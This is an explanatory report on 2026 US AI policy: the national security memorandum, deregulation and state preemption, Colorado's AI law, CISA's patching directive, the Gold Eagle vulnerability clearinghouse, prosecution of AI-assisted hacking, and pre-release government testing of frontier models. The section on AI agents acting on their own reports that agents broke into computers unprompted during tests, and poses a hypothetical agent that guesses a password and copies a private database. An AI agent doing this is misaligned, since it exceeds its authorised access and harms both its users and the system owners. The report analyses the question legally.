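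Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers both ways of taking a model. It gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partners may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, vet personnel, and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. The partnerships are defensive and voluntary. The memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which maintains the Entity List.

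NSPM-11 is mostly about getting officials to use AI, because a lead in AI gives the military no advantage if its own people can't use the models. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier models too slowly. The memorandum requires agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It also gave them until October 3 to update their purchasing so that they could bring in new models quickly from several suppliers. The stated purpose is to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, which implies that the public had access to better models.

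The order's review process could serve the same purpose. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council expects the NSA's benchmarking to give the government an intelligence advantage over time, as it learns before frontier models are released what they can do in an attack. Section 1 of the order describes cybersecurity in defensive terms, but this knowledge is also useful for offense. Section 3(b) gives developers some protection by providing for limits on how the government uses the models they share with it.

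Private companies own the asset, however. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the national security enterprise "runs on AI infrastructure it does not own". NSPM-11 tries to solve this through contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen connects these terms to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and says the memorandum leaves open whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the military may lawfully do with a model.

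Observers disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because the Biden memorandum also held human commanders responsible for military AI, but he is less sure that this administration will follow its own text. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. NSPM-11 prohibits unlawful surveillance, but it repeats the order's clause against enforcement in court and leaves sensitive issues to a classified annex.

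## Which regulation does the administration reject, and what has it removed?

Trump opens the order by attacking "overly burdensome regulation", then says that his administration "unleashed" growth and investment in AI by "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden's administration had placed on developers and researchers. The text in the Federal Register doesn't name any of those constraints, but Trump's earlier orders, and the documents that followed from them, give a fairly good idea of what he means. Most of what the administration removed in 2025 applied to federal agencies or had not yet taken effect. The administration objects more to state laws, which a president cannot repeal.

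### The measures of 2025

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order in an order that also rescinded dozens of others. The notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of the relevant part of the US Code, place the revocation at paragraph 2(ggg), the 59th item on the list. The revocation ended the legal basis for requiring developers to tell the Commerce Department about the training and safety testing of very large models, which was the part of Biden's order that affected private developers most directly.

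Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. If that took time, they had to grant all available exemptions in the meantime. The order names only two documents for revision, both budget office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. It also contains an objection unrelated to cost, that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

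The Office of Management and Budget replaced the two memoranda on April 3, 2025, with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The new memoranda push agencies to adopt AI faster but keep much of the old structure. Each major agency still needs a chief AI officer and an inventory of its AI uses. For "high-impact" uses, meaning those that heavily influence decisions about people's rights or safety, an agency must still test the system before deployment, assess its effects and provide human oversight. Both the old and new memoranda bind developers only through the terms of their government contracts.

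The AI diffusion rule is the closest match to the phrase "bureaucratic constraints." Biden's Commerce Department published it in his last week in office. It sorted countries into three groups: 18 close allies could buy advanced AI chips with few limits, adversaries such as China could not buy them, and most of the world faced caps. It also required a license to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Nvidia and Oracle objected strongly. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The older export controls on chips for China stayed in place.

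Executive Order 14179 had also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published one on July 23, 2025. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control as the plan's main concerns. The plan recommended asking businesses which federal rules hinder AI, repealing or revising those rules, and steering AI-related federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, reconsider investigations and orders from the Biden years. In December 2025 the FTC accordingly set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews.

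On the day of the action plan, Trump also revoked an order meant to support AI development, Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. It had tried to speed up the building of data centers on federal land, with conditions about clean energy. Trump also added a constraint, an order requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". That order is hard to describe as deregulation, though companies that don't sell to the government can ignore it.

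### How many duties did developers have?

Before 2025, no federal statute required an AI developer to test a model, register it or wait for approval before releasing it. Companies made voluntary promises about safety testing to the Biden White House in 2023. Developers also had to obey general laws on consumer protection, civil rights, copyright and exports, which applied to everyone else too and remain in force.

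The Commerce Department began carrying out the remaining requirement, the reporting duty, in early 2024, when it used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems answer a survey. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or running a very large computing cluster. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed these thresholds. It never finalized the rule.

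By a narrow count, developers faced one binding federal duty specific to AI, which they could meet by answering questions and which did not delay any release. A wider count could also include the diffusion rule's license requirement for model weights, which was already in the regulations when Trump took office, although nobody had to comply with it yet. Either count is small, so a defender of the order's wording has to argue that the rules Biden's officials were preparing mattered more than the ones in force. That argument has some merit.

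### The order against state laws

States had meanwhile passed their own laws. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

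Congressional Republicans tried in 2025 to stop the states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that moratorium from the budget bill. On December 11, Trump acted without Congress and issued Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he objects that fifty different state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders, and that some state laws require companies to build ideological bias into their models.

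The order doesn't reject every rule, since it calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It also tells the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. This would be a new federal regulation, and its purpose would be to preempt, or displace, state law.

Because an executive order can't cancel a state statute, this one relies on lawsuits, money and requests to other bodies. It set deadlines for most of these tasks, but by the fall of 2026 there were few results.

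| Step | Due | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Deadline missed; not published by late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11 | Deadline missed; guidance promised for the summer |
| FTC policy statement on state laws | March 11 | Deadline missed; proposal published in July |
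| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Published in March; no preemption law by October 26 |

The task force has the broadest mandate. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that it may challenge state laws on any legal basis the Justice Department can find, beyond the two that the order suggests (interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations). S&P Global (2026) reported that the task force was supposed to use the Commerce Department's list as a guide. But Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that neither the list nor the other two items due on March 11 had appeared. An unnamed White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. Axios also noted that the assignments were hard to complete in so short a time because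 the results have to survive in court.

The money comes from a federal program to extend broadband internet to places without it. States expect to have some left over after paying for the networks, and the order tells the Commerce Department to deny these "non-deployment funds" to states with onerous AI laws. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach a similar condition to their grants. A state that already had such a law could then keep its grant by promising not to enforce the law for the duration of the grant.

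The amount is large enough to affect a state budget. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) put it at $21 billion when NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, postponed the guidance in March. On June 30 about $20 billion was still on hold, and NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The delay held up money for every state, including those with no AI law that Trump dislikes. The condition is also open to legal challenge, because it resembles one a court struck down in the dispute over immigration enforcement in Trump's first term. The December order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, and the law may allow little.

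The legislative framework of March 2026 was the only major item delivered. Axios described it as four pages long and more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The December order had barred the framework's drafters from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, states' own use of AI, and most aspects of data centers. Those exceptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although that would be politically awkward.

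In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argues that a company that secretly distorts its model's answers for ideological reasons may be deceiving consumers, which federal law already prohibits. A state law that forces a company to distort its model's answers would then conflict with federal law, which would override it. The commissioners voted 2–0 for the proposal, and the public could comment until July 31.

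The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. It argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI answers are accurate enough, and that the agency can't preempt state laws that Congress has left alone. It also warned that such vague language makes it easier for officials to pressure companies informally. The preemption objection seems strong to the extent that the FTC relies on the statement itself, since a policy statement explains how an agency reads a law and doesn't create one. A court could still accept the FTC's reading of the underlying statute. The First Amendment objection shows that the proposal is far from leaving developers alone, since a federal agency would examine whether their models are biased.

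### Colorado

Trump's December order mentions only one state's law, Colorado's SB 24-205. The 2024 law covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as hiring and mortgage lending. It would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", even if unintentional. The order says this requirement may force models "to produce false results".

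Suppose a bank uses a model to predict who will repay a loan, and the bank rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often because they have lower savings on average. The predictions might be accurate. If a law leads the bank to adjust the model to reduce the gap, the administration would say the law made the model less truthful. A supporter of the law would answer that a lending decision is an action that affects the applicant, and that the state may regulate it whether or not the prediction behind it is accurate.

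Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI bias law on April 9, 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, drawing on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) announced it was seeking to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups, yet exempted discrimination meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the request to join was the administration's first move in court to limit the states' power over AI.

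The part of the argument about the exemption is narrower and probably safer. The part about unintended differences would apply well beyond AI, because federal employment law has long restricted hiring practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, and the Supreme Court upheld a similar principle for housing in 2015.

No court has ruled on either. Within days, xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked for a pause because the legislature might change the law, and a magistrate judge agreed. Under the terms reported by HR Dive (2026), xAI would file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopts new rules or a replacement law.

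Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining duties mostly concern transparency. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavorable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

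Colorado's retreat from its old law is the campaign's clearest success, but it's hard to say how much of it the federal government caused. Industry had attacked the law for two years, and Colorado had postponed it before xAI sued. The federal intervention probably made the retreat easier to justify. The FTC's July proposal used Colorado's law as its main example, although Stateline pointed out that the legislature had already repealed the provision in question.

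The suit was still pending and enforcement still suspended in October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Colorado was nevertheless writing detailed rules for January. At a hearing on October 26, the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, complained that the final rules would appear only shortly before they took effect. On its behalf, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve more months or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. The attorney general had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a promise wouldn't bind anyone later.

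ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the December order, and Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws so far that year. According to Tech Policy Press, federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without much reducing the number of laws. Some of that pressure was informal. Axios reported that the White House had contacted legislators in Republican states to change bills it disliked.

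The administration still says it prefers cooperating with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised this approach in late September.

### Did removing rules produce the growth?

Trump has said at least twice that deregulation led to investment. In the December order he wrote that his administration's changes to federal rules had "led to trillions of dollars of investments", and in June he credited the removal of Biden's constraints. Most of those trillions must be investments planned for future years, because Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the biggest builders of data centers, together spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and not all of that was for AI.

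The timing is a problem for the claim, because the same four companies were already increasing their spending by more than 50% a year before Trump returned to office. They reported spending roughly $150 billion in 2023 and $230 billion in 2024. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, private investment in American AI companies rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024. On January 3, 2025, Microsoft announced that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in that fiscal year. Work on the first site of OpenAI's Stargate project, in Texas, began in 2024, before Trump presented the project at the White House on January 21, 2025.

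The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more obvious cause of the boom, because it showed companies how much demand there might be for such systems. Most of the boom's first two years fell under the Biden order that is said to have held it back.

The best argument for the claim is about expectations. A data center costs billions of dollars, takes years to pay off and is hard to sell for another purpose, so an investor cares less about today's rules than about those of the next decade. When those rules are uncertain, investors can do better by waiting, even if the rules may turn out to be mild. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis showed in 2016 that rises in uncertainty about American policy tend to come before falls in investment. Biden's reporting rule and diffusion rule looked like first steps toward more regulation, and Trump removed that prospect. Some of the investment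 in late 2024 may have anticipated the change, because the Republican platform had promised that July to repeal Biden's AI order. Spending also grew a little faster in 2025 than in 2024.

The diffusion rule is the strongest example. Two days after the Commerce Department announced the rule's end, Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of an enormous AI data center campus. The rule would have capped the United Arab Emirates' chip purchases. The chips still needed American export licenses, but the project became much easier to plan without the caps. The project also put the investment in the Gulf rather than in the United States.

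The expectations argument can't explain why spending took off in 2023, when the federal government was becoming more interested in regulating AI and Trump's return was far from certain. And if uncertainty deters investment, the administration's campaign against state laws should have deterred some too. The December order threatened those laws without displacing them, and it raised the prospect of a national standard that Congress had not passed by late October 2026. A company preparing for January in Colorado had to plan for rules that were not final, under a statute that a federal lawsuit might delay.

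The total burden on leading developers also did not fall. They no longer had to answer a federal questionnaire after 2025, but they became subject to California's binding safety and incident reporting duties in 2026, and they kept building. This doesn't prove that rules are harmless, since investment might have been higher without them, and a licensing system could burden developers far more than a reporting duty. But Trump removed too few constraints, too late, to have caused the boom. At most, he can claim to have prevented some rules that a different successor to Biden might have written.

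## What must agencies do about cyber defense and AI-assisted crime?

Trump's officials were adding rules for federal agencies while he was removing rules for AI developers. Section 2 of the order gives civilian agencies instructions on cyber defense and offers help to states, hospitals and companies. The easiest results to examine are a June directive on patching and a July clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 concerns criminals who use AI but creates no new crime.

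### National security and military systems

The first two tasks cover systems outside CISA's authority. National security systems are those the government uses for intelligence, code-breaking, military command or weapons, and those that hold classified information or are critical to military and intelligence missions. The Committee on National Security Systems, made up of officials from many agencies, sets security rules for them. The secretary of war has the same task for all of his department's systems, including ordinary ones such as payroll.

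Under the Federal Register text, officials in both cases must "prioritize" cyber defense by July 2 through "appropriate and expeditious action". The text doesn't specify any measure to adopt or report to publish, so it would be hard to show that anyone had missed the deadline. Some secrecy makes sense because a public list of weaknesses would help attackers, but it leaves any checking mostly to Congress and internal inspectors.

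### Faster patching in civilian agencies

CISA's task was more specific, and the agency finished part of it early. On June 10, eight days after Trump signed the order, it issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, described the directive as one of several initiatives responding to the order, according to MeriTalk. It updates two older directives, so CISA had probably begun the work before the order was signed.

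An agency with thousands of computers can't install every patch at once. Under the directive, it decides what to fix first by answering four questions about each flaw:

- Can someone reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Have attackers already used the flaw? (CISA has kept a catalog of such flaws since 2021.)
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

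CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions. Each agency answers the first itself, because the answer depends on how it has set up its network. The shortest patching deadline is now three days, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, while low-risk flaws can wait. In some cases the agency must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside (CISA, 2026).

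CISA says the hurry is necessary because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Attackers can find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch, then write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't updated yet.

Agencies have a legal duty to comply, but they may not do so. CISA's 2021 directive set deadlines but no penalties for missing them, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Tenable, which sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, cites a Verizon report in which organizations fully fixed only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. That figure isn't limited to federal agencies, but it suggests that a three-day deadline is ambitious.

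The directive also affects some private companies indirectly. It doesn't apply to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with those that run systems for them, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the program that clears cloud services for government use, set a December 7 deadline for adopting matching rules. A cloud company can avoid those rules only by giving up federal customers, so the government in effect regulates part of the industry through its purchasing.

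### Help for states, hospitals, banks and utilities

Trump also told CISA to expand AI-enabled defensive tools and to make it easier for states, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure to get security tools. The order puts this work under "Binding Operational Directives and other guidance", but directives don't bind states or hospitals, so CISA has to rely on guidance and the services it offers.

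The most ambitious part is access, "where appropriate", to covered frontier models. A community bank with such a model could search its own systems for flaws before criminals do. It would still need someone to read the results and fix the flaws, and many small operators have no security staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not make clear how expanded state and local services would be funded.

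CISA is also less able to help than it once was. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that Trump had "hollowed out" the agency, ended an important arrangement for working with others and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. In October he assigned the new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure on AI. CISA has no visible role in it, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

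Other authorities have also offered help. California's governor announced a program in August to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure, according to another Wiley Rein alert, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Banks can get help from their regulators, which have more resources than any regulator of a rural water utility. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told a House committee on December 1 that the Fed works "very closely" with the industry to understand how it uses AI models to find and patch flaws, as Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

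### Grants and hiring

The budget office must search for grant money and make a finding, but it doesn't have to award any. The search is limited to money for "advanced AI vulnerability detection", which AI has already made easier. Nearly all the flaws that Mythos found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model, so money for repairs might do more good than money for detection.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had until August 1 to expand cybersecurity hiring through the US Tech Force, which brings technology specialists into government for two-year terms. OPM had already opened applications for a cybersecurity role in April. On June 2, the day Trump signed the order, OPM's director told agencies in a memo that 1,829 technology candidates, some from the Tech Force, were ready to hire (Kupor, 2026, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*). In August, OPM told agencies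 to include AI and cybersecurity hiring in staffing plans due by September 30 (Bordoloi, 2026, *OPM Directs Agencies to Prioritize AI and Tech Hiring*). That guidance covers technology jobs in general, so it is hard to tell how much the order added to work already under way.

Nextgov's *OPM seeks cybersecurity talent to join Tech Force* (2026) reported that the Tech Force initially aimed to recruit 1,000 people, after the administration had pushed out more than 19,500 technology, data and cyber workers. Even if every recruit worked in one of those fields, they would replace only about one in twenty of the people who left.

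### How the clearinghouse works

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the deadline for forming it. According to the announcement, it was already receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The announcement lists the agencies involved but names no companies, describing the private participants only as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places Gold Eagle in the Treasury. In *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, but noted that the administration had not specified who would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

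CISA gave a little more detail in mid-August, describing Gold Eagle as software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for handling vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE, and the university's CERT Coordination Center acts as a go-between when someone finds a flaw in another organization's software.

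Suppose a small town's water utility uses a program that lets operators adjust pumps from home, and the program relies on an open-source component to read incoming messages. A bank uses the same component and decides to scan it with an AI model. Before the scan, the clearinghouse can tell the bank whether another participant is already checking that component, and can suggest one that nobody has examined.

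Nobody is, so the bank goes ahead. The model finds that an overlong message can make the component run an attacker's commands, and the bank submits a report. Two other companies then report the same flaw in different words, and the software merges the three reports into one. An analyst tries the attack on a test copy to confirm that it works, so that the component's volunteer developer doesn't waste time on a false alarm.

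The clearinghouse then has to rank the flaw. Nobody has used it yet, but it is serious by the criteria in CISA's directive because the pump program is open to the internet and an attacker could automate the whole attack and take full control. The government may also know something the bank doesn't, such as that foreign hackers have been probing water systems.

The Carnegie Mellon center privately contacts the component's developer and the companies that use it in their products. The company that makes the pump program may not have realized that it was using the component. The developer writes a patch, and the pump company tests it and sends out an update. A warning can reach the utility through WaterISAC, the water industry's security body, which told its members about the clearinghouse in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

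The utility still has to install the update. If it can't stop the pumps to do that, it can take the program off the public internet in the meantime. Gold Eagle doesn't give anyone the power to make the utility do either, or to make the pump company fix its product.

### Where the process can fail

Most of those steps need people with time to spare. Luta Security, a firm that advises on vulnerability disclosure, describes open-source maintainers as "drowning" in AI-generated reports. Filtering would help them, but it would shift the backlog to the clearinghouse. Luta's chief executive, Katie Moussouris, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon center lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. The White House intends to run Gold Eagle on existing resources.

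Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, is less worried about false reports because organizations have become better at spotting them. That would ease the analysts' work, but developers would still have to fix all the real flaws. In March the security firm Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. With that delay, attackers in the water example would have a week before the utility had a patch to install.

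The clearinghouse also gathers serious, unpatched flaws in one place, where a thief could steal them instead of having to find them. Moussouris calls this a "juicy target", and the Congressional Research Service saw a similar risk in storing cyber-threat data and model details in federal systems. The government's recent security record isn't reassuring. According to Luta Security, CISA left keys to its own cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that an intruder got into part of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. That breach is weak evidence about the safety of the flaw database, because Greig mentions no connection with Gold Eagle and Carnegie Mellon runs VINCE.

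Companies must also be willing to share what they find. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said this could be one of the clearinghouse's biggest challenges. A company that reports a flaw in its own product may fear lawsuits or its regulator. A 2015 law protects many companies that share information about cyber threats. In early September it was due to expire at the end of the month, though Wiley Rein reported wide support for renewing it. The clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scans only among its members, because researchers who don't take part will keep scanning whatever they like.

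Some experts would rather the Treasury did not run it. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, so the Treasury has a reason to be involved, but Moussouris points out that the department has neither the mission nor the relationships this work requires. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the software security firm Corridor, would restaff CISA instead, and he thinks the private sector is already "doing a great job". IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have launched coordination projects.

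Stamos's point is strongest for finding and checking flaws, where companies have the models and the engineers, and weaker for warning small operators, who don't follow such projects and may not know which software they depend on. The government also has intelligence that companies lack about likely targets. Lorenc, who runs one of the private projects, considers telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government". Gold Eagle would probably do more good by warning people about flaws in a limited set of critical software than by trying to sort through every flaw.

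Its leadership has since changed. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom the Treasury had to consult in setting it up, left in November, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took over as acting director (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*).

### Prosecuting AI-assisted crime

Section 4 covers people who use AI to break into or damage a computer, or to commit another crime during a break-in. It names three existing laws, all of which could apply to a single attack on a hospital.

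| Law | Crime | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1030 | Computer intrusion and damage | Using an exploit that a model wrote to enter the hospital's network |
| 18 U.S.C. 1028 | Identity fraud | Having a model turn stolen patient records into false identities |
| 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Wire fraud, or deception for money or property by electronic communication | Sending the hospital's suppliers fake payment requests that a model wrote |

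A scammer who clones someone's voice with AI but never breaks into a computer may also commit wire fraud, but section 4 does not cover that case.

None of these laws mentions AI, but they cover AI-assisted hacking because an intrusion is illegal whatever tool the intruder uses. Trump can change how prosecutors and investigators spend their time by telling the attorney general to "prioritize" these cases. Prosecutors decline many cases they could bring, so a presidential priority may lead them to take more AI-assisted hacking cases and fewer of other kinds.

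The effect will be hard to measure, since the order sets no target and doesn't require agencies to count cases. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an intruder used AI, so an indictment may not mention it, and ordinary totals of hacking cases won't show how many involved it. Many attackers are also beyond the reach of US prosecutors. Greig notes that the United States has charged twelve Chinese nationals over hacking, but it has no extradition treaty with China.

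Section 4 could also worry security researchers, whom section 2 is meant to encourage, because a researcher who tests someone else's system with an AI model may technically access it without authorization. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Section 4 neither repeats nor withdraws that instruction.

### When an AI agent acts on its own

It is much less clear who is guilty when an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, as agents did during tests in 2026. Prosecutors can't charge the agent, because it isn't a person. To convict its user of computer intrusion, they generally have to prove that the user intended the unauthorized access.

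Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent guesses a password and copies a private database. If she expected it to visit only public websites, she probably lacked the necessary intent. The case against her would be stronger if she told it to get the prices by any means, or watched it break in once and then ran it again. Carelessness alone is unlikely to be enough to convict her. The statute punishes some intruders for damage they cause recklessly or even by accident, but only if they meant to get in. Wire fraud also requires intent, in this case an intent to defraud.

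The order doesn't resolve this. It covers "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", which describes a person who sends an agent to break in better than one who loses control of it. Trump couldn't have removed the intent requirement anyway, because it comes from the statutes. Prosecutors would have the same problem if they charged the employer instead. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, but prosecutors usually have to show that some employee had a guilty state of mind, and a court is unlikely to find one in software. Unless Congress changes the law, the victim of such a break-in may have a better chance of winning damages for negligence than of seeing anyone convicted.

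## How does the government review a frontier model before release?

Section 3 of the order covers AI models that the public can't use yet. A developer brings a model to the government, officials test its hacking ability with a secret benchmark, and the NSA's director decides whether it is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected organizations. The developer releases it to everyone else some time after that.

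The order leaves most of the practical details to the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official saying the framework "was complete by the deadline" of August 1. Officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies on August 4 but did not publish it. Public knowledge of it comes mainly from people who attended that meeting, or heard about it, and spoke anonymously to Axios and Fortune. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits, but officials let nobody scan or photograph the document at the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. The industry is therefore relying partly on memory. Fortune's account repeats some of Axios' reporting, so the two are not fully independent.

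### From first contact to release

Under section 3(b)(i), developers can start the process by asking the government whether their "model(s) under development" are covered. The Federal Register text doesn't name an office to contact, and the framework apparently doesn't settle this, since people in the industry told Axios they still didn't know how to engage the government.

At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to bring models that were as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. This lets the government test roughly what customers will get, including the safeguards. It also leaves the company less time to fix any problems the testers find, and by then its own staff may have used the model for months.

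The next step is the classified benchmark, which the Treasury, the NSA and CISA have to develop and maintain. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that allows testers to compare models by their scores. Its tasks are secret, but published tests give some idea of what they might be. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes giving the company's Astra model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and counting how often the model turned them into working attacks. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it could add harder tasks of its own.

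The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might submit a model and never see its score. The company would presumably still learn whether the model was covered, because the later steps depend on that.

The NSA's director then makes the decision, though the order's wording is ambiguous. It tells the agencies to determine the threshold and adds that "such a determination" belongs to the director, which could refer only to the threshold and not to decisions about particular models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) treats the director as responsible for those decisions too, and the order assigns them to nobody else. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other officials from the Department of War, but doesn't need their agreement. The order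 doesn't require the director to consult the Treasury, although the Treasury helps build the benchmark.

The framework reportedly defines a covered model differently. Axios' sources said that the model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies, in effect, that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

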